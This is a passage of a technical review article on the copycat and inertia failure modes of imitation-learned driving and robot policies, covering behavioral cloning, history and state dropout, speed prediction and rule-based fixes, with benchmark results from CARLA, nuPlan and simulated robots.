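# The copycat and inertia problems: imitation policies that repeat their last action

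## How copying the last action can look like good imitation

Imitation learning methods train a robot or a self-driving car from recordings of an expert, which may be a person or a program with information the learner will lack. Training produces a policy, a function (now nearly always a neural network) that turns sensor input into an action. The copycat problem is a common failure in which the policy learns to predict that the expert will keep doing what it just did, rather than working out the next action from the scene. This prediction is nearly always right in the recordings, because drivers steer smoothly and hold the brake for seconds at a time. But when the policy controls the car, it repeats its own last action, so a car that has stopped at a red light can stay there after the light turns green.

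### Behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning and treats the task as ordinary supervised learning. At each time step $t$ the recording holds an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and the action $a_t$ that the expert took. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible, which means maximising

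$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t).$$

For continuous actions such as a steering angle, many papers instead minimise the squared difference between the policy's output and the expert's action. Neither formula measures whether the car reaches its destination or how an action changes the next image.

An observation is seldom the whole state of the world. A single frame from a forward-facing camera omits the speed of the car in front and the presence of a car alongside, as Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, point out. Such a setting is partially observed. The usual remedy is to give the policy an observation history, the current observation together with a window of earlier ones:

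$$\tilde{o}_t = [o_t, o_{t-1}, \ldots, o_{t-H+1}].$$

Here $H$ counts all the frames in the window, so $H=1$ means a single image. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) count only past frames in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, so a single image is $H=0$ in their notation. Two frames are enough to estimate speed, so one would expect a longer history to help, or at worst to make no difference.

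A policy can be judged by scoring it on recordings kept back from training or by letting it run. When a policy runs in closed loop, its own actions determine what it observes next, so a small error takes the car somewhere the expert never went. The training data offer little guidance there, which makes another error more likely. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts is called distribution shift. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) restate the standard worst-case result. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step, its extra cost over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\epsilon$, because one early mistake can spoil every step that follows. DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and the expert labels the situations it reaches, reduces this growth to $T\epsilon$. But it needs an expert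 available to provide those labels, and behavioral cloning has only the recordings.

### When copying pays

In 2020 Wen and colleagues gave the copycat problem its name and proposed that it arises when two conditions hold together:

- the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time;
- the policy can easily recover past actions from its input.

A policy can work out the previous action even when it isn't given as an input. Two images taken a fraction of a second apart show how far the car moved and how sharply it turned, and from that the policy can infer how the driver was using the pedals and wheel. This makes the problem hard to remove, because designers add earlier images to let the policy perceive motion, and the car's own motion is very nearly a record of its last action.

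The previous action is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but not when the policy is in use. Wen and colleagues supported their proposal with measurements on simulated robots, where cloned policies produced more predictable action sequences than the experts did.

The two conditions let a policy copy with little error, but whether training settles on copying also depends on how well the alternative fits the recordings. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough inequality for this. Let $\epsilon_{CP}$ be the fraction of frames at which past actions fail to predict the expert's next one, and suppose for simplicity that copying has an error of 1 on each of those frames and 0 elsewhere. The policy that would earn the highest reward in use also has some error on the recordings, because images are hard to interpret,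 demonstrations are noisy and the network may fit them imperfectly. If that error is larger than $\epsilon_{CP}$, training favors copying. Training is therefore more likely to favor copying when the expert changes its action less often or the scene is harder to read. Wen, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous, since some other policy might both earn more reward and fit the data better than copying does.

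### A traffic light in numbers

Suppose a recording has 300 frames. The expert brakes at a red light for the first 150, then the light turns green and the expert holds the throttle for the other 150. A policy that outputs the expert's previous action makes 299 predictions, since the first frame has no predecessor, and gets 298 of them (99.7%) right. It would do equally well on a new recording of another traffic light, so the usual check for overfitting would not reveal the problem. Chuang and colleagues make the same point about the copycat problem in general, noting that training and validation loss are both low.

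When the policy drives, its first action is to brake, so it keeps braking and the car never starts. It is wrong in all 150 green frames, whereas it made only one error on the recording. Both figures are within the bound above. With $\epsilon$ at about 1/300 and $T$ at 300, $T\epsilon$ is about 1 and $T^2\epsilon$ is about 300.

A network that reads the light perfectly could use it to get all 299 predictions right. If the network sometimes misreads the light, even the best possible predictor of the expert may copy the previous action. Suppose the expert brakes on red and gives throttle on green, and its action switches with probability 0.005 per frame in either direction. Suppose also that the policy misreads the light in 3% of frames, independently of the previous action. Each clue is weighted by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the clue is right to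 the probability that it is wrong, and the weights of independent clues add.

- The previous action carries $\ln(0.995/0.005) = 5.29$.
- The light carries $\ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.48$.

When the car is stopped and the camera reads green, the log-odds of throttle are $3.48 - 5.29$, or about $-1.82$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.14. Counting frames gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 frames that follow a braking frame, the expert applies throttle in 500, and the camera reads green in 485 of those. The expert keeps braking in the other 99,500, and the camera wrongly reads green in 2,985 of them. The expert therefore applies throttle in only 485 of the 3,470 frames where the camera reads green, or 14%.

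A policy that outputs the more probable action therefore brakes, while one that followed the light alone would drive. Whenever the two clues disagree, the previous action is stronger evidence than the light, so the best predictor makes exactly the same choices as a copycat. It is right 99.5% of the time, compared with 97% for a policy that follows only the light. Their error rates, 0.5% and 3%, give a numerical example of the 2021 inequality.

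Waiting does not help the stopped car either. In the recordings, the expert's previous action shows exactly what colour the light was one frame ago, so earlier readings add no information, and the probability of throttle is the same 0.14 after the tenth green reading in a row as after the first. A policy that sampled its actions from these probabilities would start moving after about seven green readings on average, but it would also have nearly an even chance of setting off at some point during 150 frames of red. Better vision does change the outcome. The two clues balance when the camera's error rate falls to 0.5%, and at 0.1% the probability of throttle is 0.83.

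### Where the illustration departs from practice

The calculation assumes that the expert chose the previous action, which is true throughout the recordings but never in closed loop, where the policy chooses it. The expert's braking is strong evidence of a red light because the expert was looking at the light, but the policy's braking adds no evidence beyond the input that led it to brake. If the calculation ignored the car's previous action and started from even odds, a green reading would put the probability of throttle at 0.97.

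Assuming that misreadings are independent is also unrealistic, since glare or a parked truck can spoil the view for many frames in a row. Lasting faults make a history more useful at first, because a camera that misreads a light tends to keep misreading it. A change from red to green is therefore probably correct, and a policy that sees two frames could start moving when the reading changes. But if it misses that moment, its input one frame later pairs a green reading with a braking action. In the recordings, that pair occurs only where the reading is faulty, so the policy has good statistical grounds to stay stopped.

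Other simplifications matter less to the principle. Experts start when the car ahead moves off or the cross traffic stops, rather than switching at a constant rate, so a policy that can detect these events has more evidence for throttle. Real pedals and steering wheels take continuous values, and a network that has to infer the last action from images gets only an imprecise estimate of it, which weighs less than 5.29. Training also may not find the best predictor. Spencer and colleagues note that behavioral cloning recovers the expert's policy when the learner's class of policies contains it, the data are plentiful and the recordings cover the relevant situations. That cannot happen here, because the expert knows the colour of the light and the learner misreads it 3% of the time.

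Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, work out a cleaner version of the same mistake. In their toy problem, which they take from earlier work by Pedro Ortega and colleagues, there are $K$ levers and one of them is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and pulls it most of the time. The learner does not know, but after each pull it observes a signal, correct or incorrect, that is sometimes false. Write $c$ for the hidden fact of which lever is correct, $s_i$ for the state at step $i$ and $h_t$ for the record of states and actions so far. A learner that imitates from recordings alone estimates $c$ by

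$$p(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\,p(s_1)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \pi^E(a_i \mid c, s_i)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c),$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and $\mathcal{T}$ is the probability of what follows an action, the signal included. The factor $\pi^E$ counts each past pull as a choice by someone who knew the answer. In closed loop the learner made those pulls itself, and the correct formula drops that factor and keeps the rest.

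To illustrate the effect of the extra factor, again with made-up numbers, suppose there are five levers, the expert errs one time in ten, and the signal is false one time in ten. The expert pulls the correct lever with probability 0.9 and each wrong one with probability 0.025, so a single pull multiplies the odds that the lever is correct, relative to any one other lever, by 36. A signal of "incorrect" divides those odds by 9. So when the learner pulls a wrong lever and receives a truthful signal that it was wrong, its odds for that lever still quadruple.

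Swamy and colleagues ran both formulas with five levers for 2,000 steps, over a range of error rates. When the recordings-only learner failed, it picked a lever at random and repeated it, so it succeeded one time in five. A small change in either error rate could determine whether it failed. The learner with the corrected formula matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. Both learners computed their probabilities exactly, without training a network or running short of data, so a weak network or a small dataset cannot be the whole explanation for repeated actions. However, a toy problem with five levers gives little evidence of how often real cars or robots will behave this way.

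### Copycat, inertia and latching

The literature has several overlapping names for this problem, though they aren't quite synonyms. "Copycat problem" refers to what the policy has learned, which is to predict the expert's previous action. "Latching" refers to the policy's behaviour in closed loop, where it repeats its own earlier actions because it treats them as evidence of what the expert would do. Spencer and colleagues use "latching" for a robot that begins to brake and then keeps braking. Swamy and colleagues treat latching and the copycat problem as the same effect, and add that Ortega's group calls it "self-delusion".

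The inertia problem is narrower and specific to driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* to describe a bias in their data. When the recorded car is stationary, it almost always remains stationary in the next frame. Low speed is therefore correlated with no acceleration, and the trained policy stops too often and has trouble starting again. Wen and colleagues (2021) call this a special case of the copycat problem, whereas Chuang and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. "Special case" is the better description, because copying can also keep a car moving. In Chuang and colleagues' own example, the expert brakes at once for a pedestrian crossing the road, while a copycat policy keeps driving and brakes late or not at all.

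Inertia is harder to classify as a copycat problem because Codevilla and colleagues' network took only one image and the car's measured speed, with no observation history. But the speed substitutes for a history here, since a reading of zero is enough to tell that the car was not accelerating a moment ago. Past actions can therefore be recoverable from the input even at $H=1$, so cutting the input to one frame does not guarantee that the policy won't copy them if the input still includes speed.

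### Early reports

The oldest report that later papers cite is *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2005), in which LeCun, Muller and colleagues described a 50 cm off-road robot truck that learned to steer from a human driver, using one pair of stereo images at each step. They avoided using several successive frames because these reveal the current rate of turn, which predicts the next steering angle very well since steering is smooth. They argued that a network with that input would reproduce the current turn and the robot would "simply turn in circles". The paper reports no test of this prediction, although Wen and colleagues (2021) list it, under the date 2006, among the reports of a drop in performance. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) did report measurements in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They trained policies in the video game Grand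 Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's own navigation system. The policies received a front view and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and in one variant the plan also showed the car's own past positions. Adding past positions improved perplexity on held-out recordings, a measure of how badly a model predicts the expert's actions, from 0.989 to 0.834. In closed loop, however, the average distance between interventions fell from 268.95 to 144.92 and collisions per 100 metres rose from 3.38 to 6.49, though both results varied widely. The pattern was the same when the plan always had north at the top. Adding a road map instead of past positions also shortened the distance, to 218.94, with slightly worse perplexity, so some of the loss may come from extra input of any kind. Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting to the expert's data and did not check whether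 the policy was repeating its actions. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) reprinted the figures as evidence that cloned policies mistake the causes of the expert's actions, a diagnosis that Spencer and colleagues dispute.

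## Waymo's ChauffeurNet: hiding the car's past motion during training

An early remedy for copying came from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network that plans a car's path by imitating expert drivers. Its training used "past motion dropout", which hid the car's recent path in half of the examples so that the network had to predict the expert's next move from the road and the traffic. Later planners and robot policies use versions of this method, usually called history dropout (for any past input) or state dropout (for current readings such as speed and steering angle).

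### The scene and the trail

ChauffeurNet takes a set of top-down images as input instead of camera images. A separate perception system detects road users and traffic lights, and software draws them into these images, each of which covers 80 by 80 metres. The images also show the lanes, stop signs, speed limits, intended route and the car's own outline. They include one second of history for traffic lights and other road users. Another image shows the car's own positions over the past 8 seconds as a trail of about 40 points, one every 0.2 seconds.

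The network outputs ten future positions, also 0.2 seconds apart, with a heading and a speed for each. A controller then turns this two-second path into steering and braking. Because the trail and the output use the same time interval, extending the trail at the same spacing gives a good prediction whenever the expert holds a steady speed and curve. Leaving the trail out would create a different problem, because no other image shows how fast the car is moving.

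Bansal and colleagues trained the network on about 26 million examples, which they equate to 60 days of continuous driving. (The paper's abstract says 30 million, but 26 million examples at 0.2-second intervals do come to 60 days.)

The ChauffeurNet paper uses a stop sign to illustrate the danger of showing the network a trail of the car's past positions. In nearly every recorded frame of a car braking for a sign, the car has already begun to slow down, and the points of the trail are getting closer together. A network could therefore learn to brake only when the trail shows deceleration. In closed loop, the trail would not show deceleration until the network braked, so the network would never start braking and the car would drive past the sign. This example is hypothetical, and the paper does not report training a network that behaved this way.

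### How the dropout works

Past motion dropout changes one input image and leaves the rest of the training procedure alone:

1. Take a recorded example, with the scene images, the trail and the path that the expert went on to drive.
2. In 50% of examples, erase every point of the trail except the car's current position.
3. Train the network to predict the expert's path as usual.
4. When the network drives, always give it the full trail.

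Write $x$ for the scene images, $h$ for the trail, $h_0$ for a trail image with only the current position, $a$ for the expert's path and $\ell$ for the prediction error. Training then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(x,h),a)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(x,h_0),a)\big].$$

The network can reduce the term with $h_0$ only by using the scene, so it has to learn what stop signs and red lights imply. But the term with $h$ is the original training objective, and extrapolating the trail reduces it as much as before. A moving car's trail looks nothing like a single point, so a flexible enough network can learn to use the scene when the trail is missing and extrapolate when it is present. The trail is always present when the network drives the car, so it would still drive by extrapolation.

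In the traffic-light example from the previous section, dropout would hide the last action in some training frames, where the probability of throttle on a green reading is 0.97. But when the input shows that the car was braking, that probability is still 0.14.

Dropout can still help, because real networks use many of the same weights whether the trail is present or hidden. If the trail is always available as a nearly perfect shortcut, training does little to make the network detect stop signs, whereas with dropout half of the examples require it. Once the network has learned to detect signs, it may also do so when the trail is present, especially if training stops short of the best possible predictor. The formula doesn't determine how often this happens, so finding out requires experiments.

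A long standstill may be an exception to the two-rule argument. After 8 seconds without moving, all the points of the trail lie on the car's current position. If the software draws overlapping points as one, the network receives the same image as when the trail is hidden. In the traffic-light example, suppose every braking frame counts as a long standstill and training hides the last action in half of all frames. The probability of throttle on a green reading then rises from 0.14 to 0.94, and the car sets off. Bansal and colleagues do not discuss this effect. It would not help a car approaching a stop sign, because its trail shows that it is moving.

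When the trail is hidden, the network has no information about the car's speed. Bansal and colleagues show a training example in which the network's prediction for the next position is spread out along the road for this reason. They present this spread as a useful way to sample faster or slower paths, but hiding the trail in every example would produce a planner that cannot determine the car's speed.

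### What Waymo's tests measured

Bansal and colleagues compared five models, but all five had past motion dropout, so the comparison cannot show what it contributed. The simplest model, M0, was behavioral cloning with this dropout. The others added shifted versions of the recorded paths and then penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The last two also reduced the weight on imitation, and the final model, M4, did so by ignoring the imitation loss in a random half of the examples.

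All the models did well in simple simulated tests of following lanes and stopping for signs and red lights, with 20 scenarios for each situation. M0's success shows that imitation with dropout can produce a planner that stops at signs, but a version without dropout might also have passed.

Bansal and colleagues also removed training segments in which the car stood still for long periods, which weakens the link between being stationary and staying stationary. If their planner rarely stayed stopped, this filtering could be as much the reason as the dropout.

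M0 did much worse on harder tests. It hit a parked car in about half of the scenarios where it should have steered around one, and in some others it got stuck behind the car. It never recovered in the 20 scenarios that started it off-centre on the approach to a curve, while M4 recovered in all of them. The shifted paths in M4's training probably also discourage copying, at least in steering, because the trail in those examples leads away from the lane and the correct path leads back. Some models also stopped behind a slow car and stayed there. Any of these stops could be inertia, but Bansal and colleagues did not test whether the trail caused them.

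The most direct evidence of what the planner responds to comes from tests that changed one part of the scene and kept the rest the same. Bansal and colleagues ran 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign drawn in, and 20 with and without other vehicles, and the planner behaved correctly in all of them. This rules out, at least in those scenarios, a planner that brakes only when its past motion shows it already braking. But they tested only M4, which had every other improvement as well as dropout. Running the same test on M0, and on a copy of M0 trained with the trail always visible, would have measured the effect of dropout.

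### Dropout on simulated robots

In 2020 Wen and colleagues compared policies with and without a dropout layer on past observations. They used six simulated robots whose observations gave joint positions but no velocities. Results are the mean reward over five training runs ± standard deviation, and higher is better.

| Task | Current observation only | Past observation added | Past observation with dropout |
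|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 1300 ± 148 | 1750 ± 146 | 830 ± 330 |
| Hopper | 275 ± 40 | 293 ± 83 | 223 ± 49 |
| Humanoid | 587 ± 58 | 565 ± 80 | 577 ± 65 |
| Reacher | −79 ± 5 | −64 ± 4 | −80 ± 7 |
| Walker2d | 363 ± 86 | 592 ± 124 | 283 ± 194 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 ± 36 | 820 ± 60 | 406 ± 165 |

Dropout lowered the average reward in five tasks and made little difference on Humanoid. HalfCheetah was the only task where it beat a policy with no history, although several of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

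Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the misleading input being a single dimension in ChauffeurNet but a function of many dimensions in their own tasks. This describes ChauffeurNet poorly, because its trail is an image of about 40 positions. It may matter more that Bansal and colleagues erased the whole trail at once, whereas an ordinary dropout layer blanks individual numbers at random, and the remaining numbers can still reveal the previous action. The robot results are therefore stronger evidence against using a dropout layer on past observations than against Waymo's method.

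### Dropout in later driving planners

Tests closer to Waymo's setting use nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving in four cities. It scores planners from 0 to 100, both on the recordings and in 15-second closed-loop simulations. In the simulations, other traffic either replays the recording or reacts to the car. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) used nuPlan in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* to compare inputs about the car's own motion. Their planner, PlanTF, predicts the next 8 seconds of driving.

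| Input about the car itself | Score on recordings | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Past motion | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Current position and heading | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| The same plus speed, acceleration and steering | 88.55 | 83.19 | 74.79 |
| The same, with state dropout | 87.07 | 86.48 | 80.59 |

The planner with past motion had the best score on the recordings but by far the worst in closed loop. But removing the history did not remove every shortcut. When Cheng and colleagues changed only the steering-angle reading during a left turn, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, the planner without dropout produced a path that left the road.

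PlanTF turns each reading of the car's current state into a separate input and randomly drops some of them during training, but always keeps position and heading. It omits past motion, so the dropout was never applied to that. Dropout raised the two closed-loop scores by 3.29 and 5.80 points and made the planned path less sensitive to the readings. All the readings are available when the planner drives, so this suggests that hiding some inputs during training can change how a network behaves when none are hidden.

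The size of the benefit is less certain, because another table in the paper gives the planner without dropout 77.52 in reactive traffic instead of 74.79. Part of the 5.80 points may be variation between runs. Omitting the readings entirely works nearly as well, and on a harder set of scenarios with reactive traffic it scored higher, with 63.14 for the planner given only position and heading against 61.70 for the one with dropout. The dropout rate seems to matter too. With replayed traffic, the planner scored 83.19 without dropout, 81.70 when dropout removed readings 25% of the time, and 86.48 at 75%.

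In *CarPlanner*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied dropout to the car's history, randomly masking its past positions and current velocity. This combines the ChauffeurNet and PlanTF methods. They compared the planner with an otherwise identical version without masking. With imitation learning, masking raised the closed-loop score on nuPlan from 91.51 to 92.72. The collision-avoidance component rose from 96.91 to 98.06, while progress fell slightly. This is the cleanest comparison for driving, although the gain is small and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs. Hand-written rules also help choose among candidate paths before the car moves, which may hide some of the network's mistakes in both versions.

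The same dropout lowered the score from 94.07 to 89.51 when Zhang and colleagues trained the planner by reinforcement learning, in which the planner tries out paths and learns from a reward. They suggest that reinforcement learning already deals with misleading correlations, because the reward depends on the results of the planner's own actions. That is plausible, but the drop also has a simpler explanation. Their training method needs an estimate of future reward, and they report that dropout disturbed this estimate. A network that isn't given the car's speed will predict future reward poorly, whether or not it would otherwise have copied.

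### A drone that still copies after dropout

*SLA* (2026) reports a related experiment that hid a robot's state, rather than a record of its past motion, during training. Hiding the state in 25% of training samples raised average success from 38.1% to 79.2% across all 50 tasks of RoboTwin, a robot manipulation benchmark. The gain was smaller at higher rates, with 53.9% success at a rate of 50%, 61.9% at 75% and 56.7% when the state was always hidden. These results support hiding the state in some samples rather than in none or all, but the uneven pattern makes it hard to say which rate is best.

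*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026), a single-author preprint about a simulated drone flying between trees, is the most direct test of whether copying survives dropout. The policy's input includes the drone's last velocity command. The policy trained by behavioral cloning matched the expert's commands to within a median of 0.02 m/s on held-out recordings but completed none of its 60 missions. Lee then added data from three rounds of DAgger and trained one version of the policy with dropout, replacing both the measured velocity and the last command with their average values in half of the frames.

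To see which inputs the policy relied on, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. After dropout, swapping the last command still changed the policy's output by a median of 0.83 m/s, compared with 0.93 m/s for the second-round policy, which had no dropout. Swapping the camera image changed it by only 0.04 m/s. The policy had learned to handle frames where the last command was missing but still copied it otherwise, much as the two-rule argument predicts. Dropout did roughly halve the effect of the measured velocity, from 0.31 to 0.16 m/s.

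Without an added safety filter, the policy with dropout completed 28 of 180 missions, compared with 23 for the second-round policy and 38 for the first-round policy. Neither difference was statistically significant. Lee did not train a matching third-round policy without dropout, so these counts don't isolate dropout's effect on success. The input swaps are better evidence, though they also compare policies trained on different amounts of data.

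Dropout may have helped PlanTF more than the drone because PlanTF's shortcut is weaker. The drone's last command is within about 0.02 m/s of the expert's next one, so the camera image can add almost nothing while that command is available. PlanTF predicts 8 seconds ahead, and the car's current speed and steering only partly determine its path over that time, so the scene remains useful even when no readings are dropped. Neither paper tests this by varying how far ahead the policy predicts, with and without dropout.

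## Driving in the CARLA simulator: the car that stops and does not start again

A policy can learn to stay stopped even when its only information about the past is a speed reading. Codevilla and colleagues studied this failure, called the inertia problem, in CARLA, an open-source simulator for running driving policies in closed loop. Most later work on the problem has also used CARLA, so the remedies are easier to compare than those for Waymo's planner, although CARLA versions and definitions of failure differ.

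### How a speed reading reveals the last action

Codevilla and colleagues' network, CILRS, takes one camera image, the car's measured speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". It outputs steering, throttle and brake. A standard image network, ResNet-34, turns the image into 512 numbers, called features, which later layers combine with the speed. The network needs the speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake.

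The expert was a program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. It drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns, and it stopped for red lights, pedestrians and cars ahead. Only a speed reading of zero reveals the last action in the way described earlier, because a car at 15 km/h may be speeding up or slowing down.

The recordings have ten frames per second. If the expert waits 10 seconds at a red light, about 100 frames show zero speed, and the expert applies throttle in only the last one or two, because the car then starts to move. A network that always predicts "no throttle" at zero speed is right on about 99% of those frames. The recordings also lack examples of how to correct an unnecessary stop. Codevilla and colleagues disturbed the expert's steering at random moments so that the network could learn from the expert's recoveries, but the disturbances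 they describe did not affect the throttle or brake.

Long waits were partly new to this dataset. Codevilla and colleagues note that the recordings for an earlier network, CIL, did not include stops at red lights. When they trained CIL's small eight-layer image network on the new data, it drove poorly and fitted mainly the stretches where the expert was stopped at traffic lights. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity. Their explanation is consistent with the 2021 inequality, which implies that training favors the shortcut more when the network is worse at interpreting the scene.

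### NoCrash and the effect of more data

Codevilla and colleagues built a benchmark called NoCrash to test their policies. It has 25 routes, which the car drives in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. All the training data come from one town in four kinds of weather, while the tests also use a second town and two new kinds of weather. An episode succeeds if the car reaches its destination within the time limit and without a collision. Running a red light does not end an episode.

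An episode counts as an inertia failure if the car stays still and does not try to use the throttle for at least 8 seconds before the time limit. This definition does not depend on the cause, so it would also include a car that stays still because it mistakes a green light for a red one.

Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and found that the share of inertia failures rose with the amount of data. They present this trend as a plot, but they also give a table of the reasons why episodes ended. Its timeouts, which include inertia failures, changed as follows between 10 and 100 hours of training data (percentage of episodes):

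| Test conditions | Empty town, 10 h | Empty town, 100 h | Regular traffic, 10 h | Regular traffic, 100 h |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training town and weather | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| New weather | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| New town | 12.7 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| New town and weather | 4.0 | 42.0 | 6.0 | 28.0 |

With more data, timeouts rose sharply only when both the town and the weather were new. In the empty town under those conditions, success fell from 90.7% to 55.3% even though the car crashed less often, so timeouts account for the whole decline. In the new town with familiar weather, timeouts became less common.

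Chance may explain some of this pattern. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random seed, and one timed out more often and tended to stop the car when there was no danger. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because inertia failures again became more common with more data when they repeated the measurement using four training runs for each amount of data. The networks in these runs had not been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

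Their explanation is that driving data grow faster in volume than in variety. The extra 90 hours came from the same town and mostly showed the same common behaviors. In the training town and weather, the network trained on 100 hours ran 27% of red lights, compared with 47% for the one trained on 10 hours. In the new town and weather, the 100-hour network ran 78% and the 10-hour network 64%, so greater care at red lights does not explain why the car with more training data got stuck. Perhaps its visual features had become too specific to the training town, while a speed of zero, which is the same in any town, continued to suppress the throttle.

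### Speed prediction as a remedy

CILRS has a second output that predicts the car's current speed from the image features alone. Write $i$ for the image, $v$ for the measured speed, $\hat v(i)$ for the predicted speed, $a$ for the expert's action and $\hat a$ for the policy's. Training then minimises a sum of the form

$$\ell(\hat a, a) + \lambda\,|\hat v(i) - v|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second task. The network cannot copy the measured speed into this prediction, so it has to find visual cues for speed, such as open road, a curve or the color of a traffic light. Both outputs use the same image features, which makes these cues available for the throttle decision too. Waymo's past motion dropout hides the shortcut in some training examples, whereas speed prediction leaves it in place and tries to improve the visual evidence that competes with it.

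The table gives success rates without and with speed prediction, in percent.

| Test conditions | Empty town | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training town and weather | 92 → 97 | 72 → 83 | 28 → 42 |
| New weather | 98 → 96 | 69 → 77 | 27 → 47 |
| New town | 60 → 66 | 42 → 49 | 12 → 23 |
| New town and weather | 66 → 90 | 54 → 56 | 13 → 24 |

Codevilla and colleagues write in both the preprint and the published ICCV version that their largest gain on NoCrash is 14 points. That figure matches the gain in dense traffic in the training town and weather. Both versions also report a gain of 24 points without traffic in a new town and new weather, so the sentence understates the result.

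The 24-point gain is also the most convincing. Codevilla and colleagues estimate that, across twelve training runs with different seeds, success varied by 4% in an empty town, 12% in regular traffic and 38% in dense traffic, so the gains in dense traffic could be differences between training runs. The comparison also measures success rather than inertia, so some of the benefit may come from fewer crashes. Codevilla and colleagues still observed inertia failures with speed prediction, which they say is not a final solution.

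### Can a static view keep the car stopped?

Speed prediction might also strengthen the shortcut. Because a single image does not show motion, the network can predict a speed of zero only by recognising scenes in which cars usually stand still, such as the view from a stop line or from just behind another car. The expert usually does not use the throttle in these scenes either. When the light turns green, most of the view stays the same, so the features the network learned for predicting zero speed could help keep the car stopped.

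Codevilla and colleagues did not test for this effect. Success rose in 11 of the 12 settings above, so any harm was usually smaller than the benefit. Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) make nearly the opposite criticism in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They say speed prediction leads to many collisions, probably because it overcompensates for inertia. Their own results offer little support for this claim. In regular traffic in the training town and weather, CILRS crashed in 17% of episodes, compared with 28% for a simple version of their network that does not predict speed from the image. But the two networks also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of speed prediction.

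*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence about static views. Its network combines camera images with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, and predicts the car's next four positions. It receives data from a single moment, without a speed reading, and does not have to predict speed. Yet the car often got stuck, and it completed much more of its routes when a separate rule made it move. Chitta and colleagues suggest that an imbalance in the training data may be a major cause of inertia, alongside the speed input.

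A variation on the earlier traffic-light example shows how this could happen. Suppose the policy has no information about its last action, but the expert is waiting in 90% of the frames recorded at a stop line. The view from the stop line then gives log-odds of $\ln 9 = 2.20$ for staying stopped. If the camera misreads the light in 3% of frames, a green reading gives log-odds of 3.48 for starting, so the car starts. The car would stay stopped if the camera's error rate were above 10%, compared with 0.5% when the policy knew its last action. A static view is therefore a weaker shortcut than the last action, but it could still keep the car stopped in an unfamiliar town where the network often misreads the scene.

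### Rules that make a stopped car creep forward

Chitta and colleagues' rule acts after the network has chosen a path. If the car has not moved for 55 seconds, which they chose to be longer than the expected wait at a red light, the controller sets a target speed of 4 m/s for 1.5 seconds, so the car can advance at most about 6 metres. The rule does not apply if the LiDAR detects anything in a small rectangle in front of the car.

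They tested the rule in heavy traffic on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. The infraction score starts at 1 and falls with each collision or red-light violation. The driving score is the infraction score times route completion, averaged over all routes.

| Speed as input? | Creep rule? | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Infraction score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No | No | 46.35 | 78.28 | 0.63 |
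| No | Yes | 56.68 | 92.28 | 0.62 |
| Yes | No | 37.34 | 64.27 | 0.65 |
| Yes | Yes | 45.35 | 86.22 | 0.52 |

Without the rule, adding speed to the input reduced route completion by 14 points, as expected if speed is a stronger shortcut than a static view. The rule recovered most of the lost distance for the network with speed, but the car also committed more infractions. The figures without speed come from the best of three training runs. Driving scores with creeping ranged from 49.49 to 56.68 across those three runs. The network with speed scored 45.35, which is below that range, but this score comes from only one training run.

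Creeping leaves the policy unchanged, so the car still loses almost a minute each time it gets stuck and may stop again at the next light. The LiDAR check can prevent a collision with something directly ahead, but it does not detect traffic lights, so the car would creep through a red light that lasted longer than 55 seconds. Chitta and colleagues say their solution "deserves more study" and call finding a more principled remedy one of the main challenges for imitation learning in driving.

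### Choosing a speed from the surrounding traffic

One alternative is to choose the car's next speed without using its current speed. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, use an existing imitation model to plan the path and a separate pipeline to decide how fast to drive along it:

1. Software draws nearby road users as boxes in a small top-down image.
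2. A network called a β-VAE compresses the image into 128 numbers. Training encourages each number to represent a separate aspect of the scene.
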